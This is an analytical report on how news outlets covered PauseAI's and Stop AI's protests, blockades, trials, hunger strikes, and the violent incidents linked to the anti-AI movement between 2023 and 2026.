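At its demonstration on 30 June 2025, PauseAI made a narrower complaint than at earlier ones. Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, voluntarily promising to test new models before release and to be open about the results and any government involvement in the testing. In *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), PauseAI accuses the company of breaking these promises when it released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March without a safety report. Google published a short "model card" a month later, with no details of any outside testing. When Fortune asked whether governments had been involved, Google would not answer. PauseAI's ultimate goal was still a pause, but at this demonstration it asked for a clear definition of when a company has "deployed" a model, a timetable for safety reports, and the names of the outside testers.

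The 60 to 75 participants staged a mock trial of the company outside its office. Many of them had probably come to London for PauseAI's first training conference, which had just brought together around 60 volunteers from several countries. One of the protesters Loubser interviewed had flown in from Philadelphia. *One year of PauseAI UK* explains that the group regularly uses conferences to increase turnout at protests, because people sign up for a speaker event more readily than for a demonstration.

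Loubser's article about the protest, published in the Islington Tribune four days later, is the only story that clearly covered it. The article reported the fear of extinction, the threat to jobs and a reply from Google DeepMind. Business Insider may also have covered the protest, but PauseAI's press page lists that coverage without a date. Even if it did, PauseAI's biggest protest up to then received less coverage than a protest by about 20 people in Westminster the year before.

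### The letter to Google DeepMind

The complaint got much more prominent coverage two months later, without a demonstration. On 29 August 2025 PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that repeated the protest's three demands almost word for word. TIME, which got the letter exclusively before publication, reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed it, including former defence secretary Des Browne. Nolan (2025) covered it for Fortune the same day in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust' over delayed Gemini*. The regulatory news service MLex summarised the letter on 1 September in *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025).

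PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now carries the names of 63 parliamentarians, though only 14 are members of the House of Commons. Another 22 are peers or bishops, and 27 sit in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories came from more than ten parties, which made it difficult to dismiss the letter as the work of a fringe group.

The June protest can't be credited with this coverage. PauseAI UK says that volunteers emailed their representatives and asked them to sign the letter, and there is no evidence that the mock trial in King's Cross persuaded any of them to do so. The protest and the letter were part of the same campaign, but the letter gave editors more to report, including well-known names, an accusation against Google and, in TIME's case, an exclusive. According to Miller, TIME's article also established that Google had not given the UK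 AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release, which was itself news. The headlines named the lawmakers and Google but not PauseAI, though all three stories credited the group with publishing or writing the letter.

### The London march of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK and the present-harms group Pull the Plug led a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* gives an estimate of 300 at the peak and cites Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. Lloyd Evans of The Spectator saw only about 100 at the rally beforehand, which fits the other figures if people joined later. The march was at least four times the size of the Google DeepMind protest.

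Coverage was much wider too. Miller lists The Wall Street Journal, The Independent and MIT Technology Review, and Transformer published a long report from the route. Seven weeks later, Evans (2026) published a mocking first-person piece, *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, which made fun of the organisers' promise of a free hot meal. In all the coverage that can be checked, the march was the main subject.

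The march was less clearly a story about AI risk. Transformer's reporter found protesters worried about data centres, water use, stolen artwork and children's safety, with the environment among the most prominent concerns, while PauseAI's leaders spoke of extinction. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, one marcher felt that the day was mostly about disliking billionaire tech executives and would regret having gone if journalists reported it that way. The same marcher thought the early coverage was surprisingly positive in the local news site SWLondoner and mixed in MIT Technology Review. The march was a publicity success for the wider movement against AI, but PauseAI had to share the attention with causes that do not require a pause.

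### Did coverage grow with turnout?

The table summarizes the demonstrations above. Other outlets may also have covered them, and some of the stories counted may have been copied from one another.

| Protest | Turnout | Outlets with a story | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels, 23 May 2023 | 5 | Politico | The protest |
| UCL, London, 24 May 2023 (not PauseAI's own) | About 6 | The Verge, Fortune, BBC, TIME and others | Altman's visit |
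| Several countries, 21 October 2023 | Not known | None found | None |
| Bletchley Park, 1 November 2023 | Not known | Islington Tribune, Peeps | The protest |
| OpenAI, San Francisco, February 2024 | Dozens | Bloomberg, VentureBeat, NHK World Japan and five others | The protest |
| Thirteen countries, 13 May 2024 | About 20 in London | TIME, Wired | The protest |
| Several countries, February 2025 | Not known | Westminster Extra | The protest |
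| Google DeepMind, London, 30 June 2025 | 60 to 75 | Islington Tribune, possibly Business Insider | The protest |
| London march, 28 February 2026 | About 300 | The Wall Street Journal, The Independent, MIT Technology Review, The Spectator, SWLondoner, Transformer | The march |

Through the end of 2025, coverage did not grow with turnout. Politico covered a protest by five people in 2023, and the Islington Tribune covered the 2025 Google DeepMind protest, which drew at least 60. The sample is small enough that one missed national story about the DeepMind protest would weaken the contrast, though it would not produce an upward trend.

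The 2026 march is consistent with the idea that larger protests get more coverage, but other things had also changed. A second group with its own supporters helped organise it, and it took place in a week when, as Transformer noted, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon dominated the headlines. Reporters may also ignore differences between 5 and 75 people and start to pay attention somewhere in the hundreds, but one large march is not enough evidence to tell. A record turnout was not enough by itself to attract coverage, because PauseAI had also called the June 2025 protest its biggest yet.

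Two other protests in 2026 suggest that a large turnout still did not guarantee coverage. In the same month as the London march, around 100 people demonstrated outside the European Parliament in Brussels, according to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*. That was twenty times the size of the Brussels protest Politico had covered, yet Miller's review of the year lists three outlets for the London march and none for Brussels. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a participant's account of a PauseAI conference whose attendees also met congressional staff, describes a well-organised protest that drew limited attention from outsiders. The participant still valued the protest for the solidarity it built among those present.

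## What coverage did Stop AI's blockades, arrests and trials receive?

Stop AI's blockades of OpenAI and most of the court hearings that followed received mainly local coverage. The group made national news in November 2025, when a member of its defence team served Sam Altman a subpoena in front of a theatre audience. A few foreign outlets also covered the jailing of one of its members in August 2026. Stories of violence spread much further, first when a cofounder of Stop AI allegedly threatened OpenAI's staff, and again in April 2026, when a man allegedly threw a firebomb at Altman's home. Stop AI and PauseAI both say that man was never a member.

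Reporters get more chances to write about a protest when protesters break the law. PauseAI's demonstrations were over in an afternoon, but chaining OpenAI's doors in February 2025 led to arrests, hearings, a trial and a jail sentence over the next eighteen months. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, the defendants readily admitted what they had done and went to court over misdemeanour charges to draw attention to their cause.

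### The blockades of 2024 and 2025

On 12 September 2024 Stop AI members blocked the road outside OpenAI's building at 1515 Third Street in San Francisco. They blocked the entrance to its offices at 575 Florida Street on 24 September and again on 21 October. These dates come from a notice inviting supporters to the January 2025 trial of Stop AI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, in which the group warned that the court would probably postpone the trial by a few weeks. In December 2025 the two men were still awaiting trial.

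These three blockades seem to have received no news coverage at the time, although short local items are easy to miss. All three took place on working days, when they could have obstructed OpenAI's staff.

The blockade that received coverage took place on Saturday 22 February 2025, when OpenAI's offices were closed. The main official account is the San Francisco District Attorney's press release, *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS*, which draws on evidence from the later trial. Protesters chained and padlocked the front door and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters they were on private property but could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. The protesters refused, so the officers cited them and cut the chain.

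Other accounts differ in some details. Levy, in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, a report for the local radio station KALW, described three members chaining themselves to the doors to stop employees from going to work. KQED, whose reporter photographed the February protest, agrees with the prosecutors that the chain went on the door. Levy also placed the event in the previous year, which would be 2024, and may have combined two blockades. FOX LA, relying on the San Francisco Chronicle, reported three arrests, while the prosecutors mention only citations. This difference is easier to reconcile because California police often arrest people for misdemeanours and then release them with a citation.

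FOX LA's story was probably copied from KTVU, the Fox station for the San Francisco area, since it credits KTVU's interviews. It explained the protest well for a short television item. The opening sentence mentions "human extinction", and a protester argues that nobody should build a system smarter than people without proof that it will stay safe. But the protesters also wanted further investigation into the death of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI employee who had accused the company of breaking copyright law. The medical examiner had ruled his death a suicide. Much of the story was about Balaji, which left less room for AI risk.

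The February blockade received more coverage than the earlier ones, though it probably caused OpenAI less trouble. One likely reason is that Stop AI had announced beforehand that people would risk arrest, which gave reporters time to get there.

### The subpoena and the pretrial hearings

In November 2025, a member of the Stop AI defendants' legal team served Altman with a subpoena to testify at their trial. Altman was on stage at the time with Steve Kerr, the coach of the Golden State Warriors basketball team, at the Sydney Goldstein Theater in San Francisco. KQED and Goldman both write that the incident made national headlines.

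Reichstadter told KQED that the blockades had "gotten attention around the world" and were the reason for the subpoena. Altman could not have received a subpoena if nobody had faced charges, but the blockades had attracted little attention outside San Francisco until Altman, who was already famous, received it in public.

The subpoena worked better as publicity than as a way to get evidence. Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw it out, and on 21 November Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to the trial judge. A judge quashed it in December, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. The defence hoped to issue it again, but there is no sign that Altman ever testified.

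The hearing of 21 November drew mostly local coverage. Levy reported for KALW that the group acted because it feared extinction, and quoted Reichstadter, who said he was willing to go to jail because his children's future was at stake. Despite the headline on Levy's report, the trial did not begin that day. The court postponed it until 5 December and later until 29 January 2026.

KQED published a longer story on 5 December, prompted by Reichstadter's arrest after he returned to OpenAI the previous day in apparent breach of a court order. He was in jail without bond when the story appeared. Most of the article was about the protesters' reasons, which it explained more fully than any other local report. It quoted all three defendants on the danger, described what OpenAI means by AGI, and cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. The third defendant, Wynd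 Kaufmyn, who had taught at City College of San Francisco for 40 years, said there was a credible risk of extinction within one to three years.

### Kaufmyn's trial and jail sentence

Kaufmyn was the first member of Stop AI to stand trial in San Francisco. Before her first appearance in court, about 20 members of the group held a press conference at City Hall. Only one news outlet, Gazetteer SF, came. Kaufmyn pointed out that the court had issued the order to appear only the previous Thursday, which left little time to publicise the trial, and said that a lot of people were probably watching the livestream. Gazetteer SF added that the group had little presence online, that its organisers could be hard to reach, and that most of its events were poorly attended.

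Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. The defence suited Stop AI, which wanted publicity, because it could turn a trespassing case into an argument about whether AI threatens humanity. The group had promised that a jury of ordinary people would consider the extinction threat for the first time in history. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified as an expert witness.

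In June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site, reported the verdict and attributed the facts to the District Attorney's office. The office's press release lists the charges and describes the chain and the police's offer to let the protesters use the pavement, but it does not explain why anyone was protesting or mention extinction. The District Attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can endanger public safety "as a means to an end".

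Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reported that Kaufmyn received 14 days in jail, of which she would serve about seven because each day in custody counted as two. She also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service. Judge Michael Begert dismissed the charge of interfering with a business on First Amendment grounds, so her conviction stands on three counts. Mandelman, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, had once attended Kaufmyn's divorce party, and she hoped to win him over to the cause. The article explains that Stop AI expects AI to cause human extinction, but its headline mentions only her sentence and her hope of reconnecting with Mandelman.

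The jailing received wider coverage than the trial. On 14 August, the day Kaufmyn reported to jail, *At 69, she's the first person jailed for protesting AI* (Shugerman, 2026) profiled her in the San Francisco Standard. Four days later, stories appeared in Britain, Israel and elsewhere in the Middle East: International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026), ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* ("The first in the world", 2026) and Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026). On 19 August, the American news programme Democracy Now! interviewed her from jail.

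The foreign stories show little sign of original reporting. Al Bawaba's short item reproduced a post from X, and ynet's carried a stock photograph and no reporter's name. Both quoted Kaufmyn saying that she was not the one who should be in jail, which suggests a common source. ynet reported her claim that the race towards superhuman AI endangers humanity, and added that the jury had not accepted this as a reason to break the law. Al Bawaba quoted her on "the dangers" of AI but did not say what they were.

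All of these outlets presented Kaufmyn as the first person jailed for protesting against AI, though Democracy Now! said only that she was "believed to be" the first. The claim is true only if "jailed" means sentenced to jail after a conviction, because Reichstadter had been in a San Francisco jail the previous December after protesting outside OpenAI. It is unclear what became of the charges against him. He attended the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, and Gazetteer SF described him as currently affiliated with Stop AI, although the group had said in April that it had removed him.

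### The lockdown at OpenAI

For the hearing on 21 November 2025, Stop AI invited the press to the courthouse steps at 8 a.m. to hear all three defendants, their lawyers and AI experts. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, an essay by the critic Nirit Weiss-Blatt, reproduces the invitation, which quoted Kirchner on his "legal and moral obligation" to stop OpenAI. Kirchner posted before dawn that he was no longer part of Stop AI, and the judge issued a warrant for his arrest because he missed the hearing.

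That day OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Wired broke the story, based on messages to employees on the company's internal chat system. According to one message, quoted in Futurism's *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat*, someone from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". Wired also reported an allegation that he might have tried to get weapons. A senior member of the security team told staff there was no sign of an active threat. Wired did not name the man, but Stop AI identified him as Kirchner the next day.

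What Kirchner did and intended remains uncertain. People who called the police that day said he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people", Goldman reports. Stop AI accused him of assaulting one of its members and said his statements made it fear he might get a weapon and use it against people who work on superintelligence. But it also said it knew of no specific threat and did not think he had a weapon. The group had met him after the assault, when he accepted responsibility. It had warned the security teams of the major AI companies after finding his home unlocked and empty. The arrest warrant KQED reported was for missing court, and there is no public record of Kirchner's own account or of any charge over the alleged threats.

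The story reached The Atlantic, City Journal and the technology press. By early December, Futurism described Kirchner as on the run and hiding from police, which assumed he knew they were looking for him. His friends feared for his safety. Goldman reported that he was still missing in April 2026. When Kaufmyn's case came to court, nobody in Stop AI had seen him, and she asked him on the press conference livestream to get in touch.

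### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set an outer gate on fire. Less than an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away. He had allegedly struck the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn down the building and kill the people inside. According to Fox News, authorities said he was carrying kerosene, a lighter and some of his writings. Nobody was hurt.

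Prosecutors allege that Moreno-Gama travelled from Texas to kill Altman. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), they also say he had a document with the names and addresses of AI executives. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* lists the federal charges as attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, a category that includes firebombs under federal law. California also charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, among other offences.

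He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, the Associated Press reported in *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. His public defender, Diamond Ward, accepts that he was seriously unwell but disputes the charges, calling the case "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). Police also considered whether he had help, and were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026).

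At a hearing on 8 July, the defence said that Moreno-Gama had been in acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. His diagnosis could make him eligible for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment, but Ward was not yet seeking it. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence justifies a trial. The outcome of that hearing is unclear, and there is no known verdict in the state or federal case.

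Both protest groups condemned the attack, and both had encountered Moreno-Gama online. PauseAI said that he had joined its public Discord server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. One message, from 3 December 2025, read: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Stop AI said that he had joined its public forum, introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and that he stopped posting after someone told him firmly that it would. These are the groups' own accounts, though others can check the Discord messages.

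### How far the stories spread

The table lists outlets known to have covered each event, so it shows the kinds of outlet that took an interest but not the total number of articles.

| Event | Local | Technology press | National and foreign | Did the coverage give reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three blockades, September to October 2024 | None found | None found | None found | No coverage found |
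| Chained doors, February 2025 | KTVU, reprinted by FOX LA; San Francisco Chronicle | None found | None found | Yes, in KTVU's story |
| Subpoena, November 2025 | KQED, in a later story | Not known | National headlines, according to KQED and Goldman | Yes, in KQED's story |
| Hearing and Reichstadter's arrest, November to December 2025 | Levy for KALW; KQED | None found | None found | Yes |
| Kaufmyn's trial and verdict, 2026 | Gazetteer SF; Local News Matters | None found | None found | Yes, in Gazetteer SF's story |
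| Kaufmyn's sentence and jailing, 2026 | Gazetteer SF; Shugerman for the San Francisco Standard | None found | Democracy Now!; International Business Times UK; ynet; Al Bawaba | Varied, from a danger to humanity to unspecified dangers |
| Lockdown, November 2025 | KQED; San Francisco Standard | Wired; Futurism; Techdirt | The Atlantic; City Journal | Yes, mostly to explain Kirchner's state of mind |
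| Attack on Altman's home, April 2026 | ABC7 San Francisco; Maxwell for SFist | Not known | Associated Press, CNN, NPR, Bloomberg, Fox News, Fortune and others | Yes, as the suspect's alleged motive |

The attack on Sam Altman's house became national news at once. Gold's *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's house charged with attempted murder* covered it for CNN, and local stations republished the story. WYSU (2026), an Ohio public radio station, ran NPR's report. In Ireland, The Journal's *Man charged with attempted murder after Molotov cocktail thrown at home* reported that the suspect had an anti-AI document. Interest lasted for months. In New Zealand, 1News ran the Associated Press's *Suspect of OpenAI CEO's home attack was in 'mental health crisis'* (2026), on a brief hearing where the judge postponed the arraignment by three weeks and kept the suspect in custody. When Kaufmyn's case came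 to court, one local reporter attended the press conference.

Many of the attack stories were copies of agency reports, but the difference in coverage would remain without them because several national organisations did their own reporting. That difference does not show that violence draws attention to AI risk more efficiently than a blockade does, because an attempt to kill one of the world's best-known executives would have been front-page news whatever the motive. The subpoena is a better comparison for Stop AI because it also involved Altman but was peaceful, and it too made national news.

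Stories about violence also presented the fear of extinction differently. KQED let the defendants argue their case at length and included Hinton's estimate. NPR's first sentence mentioned AI's "purported risk to humanity" as something a suspected attacker had written about. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that most Americans are pessimistic about AI, but generally because of more immediate concerns such as jobs and human relationships. Readers of the NPR or Inquirer story could have learnt that some people fear extinction, but they would have first encountered the idea as a possible motive for murder.

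The attack led to a detailed profile of PauseAI and Stop AI in Fortune, in which Goldman explained the groups' history, their split and their rules against violence. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened. She told Goldman that she had been switching between work she was proud of and questions about a man she did not know, and called the supposed connection a smear.

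### The dispute over responsibility

Jenkins, whose office would convict Kaufmyn two months later, used a news conference about the attack to criticise the "often incendiary rhetoric" in discussions of AI. After the lockdown, Weiss-Blatt had argued in Techdirt that talk of AI doom can radicalise people, using Kirchner as her example. Kirchner had said that almost anything he did would be justifiable because OpenAI was going to "kill everyone and every living thing on earth". After the attack on Altman's home, Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that young, anxious followers who are looking for a purpose can become radicalised without anyone explicitly calling for violence. She named Eliezer Yudkowsky, coauthor of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as someone who keeps insisting that extinction is imminent. She also cited a 2024 documentary in which Elmore urges activists to understand how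 little time is left, though she accepted that Elmore never advocates violence.

Elmore's reply was mainly about membership. Moreno-Gama had joined only the Discord server, which was public, international and separate from the channels PauseAI US uses to organise, and he had never held any role. PauseAI vets its volunteers and forbids violence. This answers the suggestion that he was one of its activists, but Weiss-Blatt's argument does not depend on that, since a message can frighten someone who never joins the group spreading it. Elmore also expected that as people learned more about the subject, they would be able to tell the movement's parts apart and would find it harder "to paint [all of us] with one brush".

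Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, warned against that kind of conflation. He distinguishes groups that want to destroy technology by force from groups that want regulation or a pause, and thinks it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of the second kind. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers of the early nineteenth century who, in his account, objected to how employers introduced machinery and turned to violence after nobody listened. He advises engaging with critics of AI because ignoring them breeds resentment and can push a few people towards extremes. This is nearly the reverse of Weiss-Blatt's explanation, since it treats dismissing people's fears as a cause of the danger.

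Kirchner's case supports Weiss-Blatt's argument better than Moreno-Gama's does. Kirchner cofounded the group, and its press invitation quoted him saying that allowing OpenAI to develop superintelligence was like allowing the murder of people he loved. Someone who believes that literally may find it hard to see why a sit-in is enough. But his colleagues believed much the same, and they disavowed him after the alleged assault and warned the companies when he disappeared. Moreno-Gama posted 34 messages on PauseAI's server in two years, and if his lawyer is right about the psychosis, it is hard to know how much any argument influenced him.

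Two cases cannot show whether alarming rhetoric makes violence more common, because nobody knows what either man would have done without it. It would help to know how many people hold the same beliefs and do nothing dangerous, and there seem to be a great many. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, describes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the problem is and how willing they are to take drastic measures. Even if such rhetoric carries some risk, protest groups are not the only source of it. Among her reasons for blocking the doors, Kaufmyn cited Altman's remark that the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us".

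Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that some members had become anxious about being associated with the attack. She thought the attack made their work more important, because nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". The evidence for her view is as weak as the evidence for Weiss-Blatt's. Moreno-Gama stopped posting on Stop AI's forum when someone told him he could not talk about violence there, and several months later he allegedly travelled to San Francisco with a plan to kill.

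## What coverage did the 2025 hunger strikes receive?

In September 2025 one man fasted outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, two fasted outside Google DeepMind in London, and a fourth livestreamed his fast from India. Neither company responded publicly. Reporters did more original reporting on these four fasts than on any earlier PauseAI demonstration or Stop AI blockade. Most stories appeared within about a week, on business and technology sites and in the San Francisco press.

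### The strikes day by day

Guido Reichstadter ate a last meal of chicken and pasta on 31 August and sat down outside Anthropic on Monday 1 September, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*. Other reports imply that he started a day later. SFGATE's *At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week* called Tuesday 9 September his eighth day. Zhou (2025), in The Epoch Times's *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco*, dated Reichstadter's letter to Anthropic's chief executive to 2 September, and Reichstadter told another outlet that he delivered it on his first day. The earlier date is more likely, because Morgan describes a chalkboard that read "Hunger Strike Day 1" on 1 September. That day was Labor Day, so some reporters may have counted from the first working day. Every report that gives his age puts it at 45.

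The letter asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to stop developing the technology and do all he could to stop the global race. If Amodei refused, Reichstadter wanted him to explain in person what gave him the right to put people in danger. He told The San Francisco Standard that he would fast until Amodei agreed to meet him.

Michaël Trazzi gave reasons for targeting Anthropic even though it presents itself as the safety-minded company. He did so in a comment under *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy*, a post reproducing Reichstadter's statement on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk. Trazzi thought that Anthropic's employees cared more about safety than employees at rival companies did, and that a hunger striker at the entrance would make them argue among themselves. He added that Amodei had spoken more about the danger than other chief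 executives, and would look inconsistent if he acted against the protester. Trazzi predicted that strikes would follow at other companies, and a few hours later he started one.

Trazzi, a 29-year-old former AI safety researcher from France who made videos about AI policy, began fasting outside Google DeepMind on 5 September. *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (Remmelt, 2025) reproduced his opening statement the next day. The statement asked Demis Hassabis only to say publicly that Google DeepMind would halt the development of frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same, which was much less than Reichstadter had asked of Amodei. In interviews Trazzi asked for slightly less than this, a promise to stop releasing such models. Denys Sheremet, a student who had flown in from Amsterdam, joined him around 7 September with the same demand and planned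 to stay for one to three weeks.

On 11 September Trazzi announced that he had fainted and was stopping on the advice of two doctors. Sheremet continued until 23 September, fasting for 16 days, according to ThePrint's *An IIT & Berkeley graduate is fasting to stop AI takeover*. Reichstadter fasted for 30 days, so until about 30 September, but did not get his meeting.

The Indian supporter was Samuel Shadrach, a 24-year-old engineering graduate in Bengaluru who streamed his fast on YouTube. He wanted governments, especially those of the United States and China, to sign a binding treaty against building superintelligence. He had committed to at least 18 days and was on day 13 when ThePrint profiled him in late September. It isn't clear when he stopped. He offered to fast in person with the others if someone solved his visa problem and funded him, and he put the cost at $20,000.

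Morgan reports that neither company responded to the strikes. Most companies and governments accused of misusing AI at least defend themselves. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 disputes, including those over the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the algorithm that graded British school-leavers in 2020. It records a symbolic response or none at all in only two cases, the strike at Anthropic and the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause. It attributes the letter's failure partly to its warnings of harms that had not yet happened and partly to its challenge to the industry's commercial direction. Both explanations also fit the hunger strike.

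The companies' silence probably also limited coverage, since a meeting, a refusal or a call to the police would have given reporters something new to write about. Instead, the main daily change was the number on Reichstadter's chalkboard, and several headlines consisted of little more than that number.

### When the stories appeared

Reichstadter posted his statement on X on 3 September, the third day of his hunger strike. The first known story, Wilkins's *Anti-AI Activist on Day Three of Hunger Strike Outside Anthropic's Headquarters* in Futurism, followed almost immediately and was based on that statement. Wilkins interviewed a campaigner from a different group but apparently not Reichstadter.

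The second strike turned a local story into a transatlantic one. Business Insider interviewed both Reichstadter and Trazzi for *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025), published on 8 September. It then ran *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* (2025), a first-person essay based on a conversation with Trazzi on the fourth day of his strike. SFGATE and Futurism visited Reichstadter around 9 and 10 September, and The San Francisco Standard's reporters went on 12 September. They had expected to listen to a call between Reichstadter and Trazzi but learned that Trazzi had ended his strike. The next day they watched Reichstadter talk to Sheremet on FaceTime instead.

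The table lists the stories in chronological order. The last three are hard to date, though The Telegraph's headline suggests its story ran early in the London strike.

| Published | Outlet | Occasion | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 September | Futurism (Wilkins) | Reichstadter's statement | Mostly from the statement |
| 8 September | Business Insider | One week of fasting; second strike begins | Interviews with both men |
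| About 8 September | Business Insider (*I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London*) | Trazzi's fourth day | Trazzi's own account |
| About 9 September | SFGATE | Second week begins | Visit to Reichstadter |
| About 10 September | Futurism (Wilkins, in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*) | Ninth day | Interview outside Anthropic |
| 14 September | The San Francisco Standard | Two weeks; Trazzi stops | Visit and FaceTime call |
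| 15 September | The Epoch Times (Zhou) | Interview on the ninth day | Interview and photograph |
| Late September | ThePrint | Shadrach's thirteenth day | Interview |
| Not known | The Verge, The Telegraph, Sky News | London strike | Probably interviews |

Seven of these stories are based on an interview with at least one of the strikers, and the last three probably are too, for a total of about ten. PauseAI's demonstration at OpenAI in February 2024 led to eight known stories, but only two or three may have been original.

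Six of the dated stories appeared between 8 and 15 September, despite the news of Charlie Kirk's killing that week. The only story firmly dated after 15 September is ThePrint's profile, which ran because a new person had started fasting. By then Reichstadter had fasted for more than three weeks, far longer than when most reporters visited him, yet no outlet seems to have run a news story when he ended his fast. Editors who had already covered day nine had little reason to cover day 19. There would have been another round of coverage if he had collapsed or if Amodei had come down to meet him.

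Later news stories mentioned the strike as background. In March 2026, Trazzi helped lead a march of nearly 200 people to Anthropic, and Futurism began its report by recalling that the hunger strike had failed to pause development of the company's AI model, Claude.

### Copies and rewrites

Business Insider's first story seems to have spread furthest. Automated blogs republished it and Trazzi's essay in full. Midian182, a staff writer at the technology site TechSpot, rewrote the story as *Activists launch hunger strikes outside DeepMind and Anthropic offices* and credited Business Insider. The Hans India's *Activists Launch Hunger Strike Against AI Development* and Gadget Review's *Protesters Target Anthropic and Google DeepMind* show no sign of new reporting. Gadget Review repeated Amodei's forecast about office jobs, which Business Insider had used as background. A web search for the strike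 would therefore return far more than ten stories, but the extra ones came from people who had never spoken to the strikers.

Ten original stories about a few people is a lot by the usual standard for hunger strikes. In Britain, jailed activists from the direct-action group Palestine Action began a hunger strike in October 2025 that became the country's largest since 1981. *The UK media's silence on the Palestine Action activists' hunger strikes* (2025) counts 12 mentions in mainstream British newspapers over the first seven weeks, two of them in The Daily Telegraph. The article is a complaint about neglect, and its count leaves out broadcasters and news websites, which produced most of the coverage of the AI strikes. Still, the count suggests that editors don't feel obliged to cover a hunger strike, even a large and dangerous one.

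### Demands, reasons and distress

Trazzi made his demand conditional on rivals also stopping so that Hassabis could reasonably accept it, but coverage often omitted the condition. Business Insider quoted the demand accurately in its story, but the summary at the top said that both men wanted AI companies to halt development, and rewrites by other outlets followed the summary. Gadget Review described the two men as "demanding AI development pause", and The Hans India reported a call for an immediate pause in the race. The San Francisco Standard instead attributed Trazzi's condition to both men, although Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop whatever its rivals did. Many readers would have thought that both men were starving until AI stopped, which is a much easier demand to dismiss than Trazzi's.

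Reporters did a better job of covering the strikers' reasons. SFGATE described two of Reichstadter's scenarios. In one, rogue actors use AI to make biological weapons. In the other, AI gradually displaces people from governments and other institutions and takes the resources they need to survive. The San Francisco Standard noted that Amodei had signed the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Zhou gave Reichstadter's arguments the most space. He told her that a company that releases a model able to design bioweapons should expect someone to get around its safeguards, and that an engineer might already have thought of the breakthrough that leads to AGI.

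Trazzi's essay gives the clearest account of the danger because it is in his own words. He feared that AI would become able to automate its own research and build ever more powerful successors without human oversight, which he thought more likely than not before 2030. He did not think that current models could directly cause a catastrophe. An editor working from a press release might well have reduced this to a general warning that AI could kill everyone.

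Wilkins's first story quoted Reichstadter's warnings, but he also wrote that scholars thought AGI was probably decades away, if it ever came, and that companies played up the race to impress investors and scare regulators. Much of the rest concerned StopGenAI, a group that raises money for people who have lost income to generative AI. His second story, written after he had interviewed Reichstadter, was far more sympathetic and dealt with the risk directly. Both his first story and Business Insider's presented Reichstadter as part of Stop AI, so the group got publicity from a strike it may not have organised.

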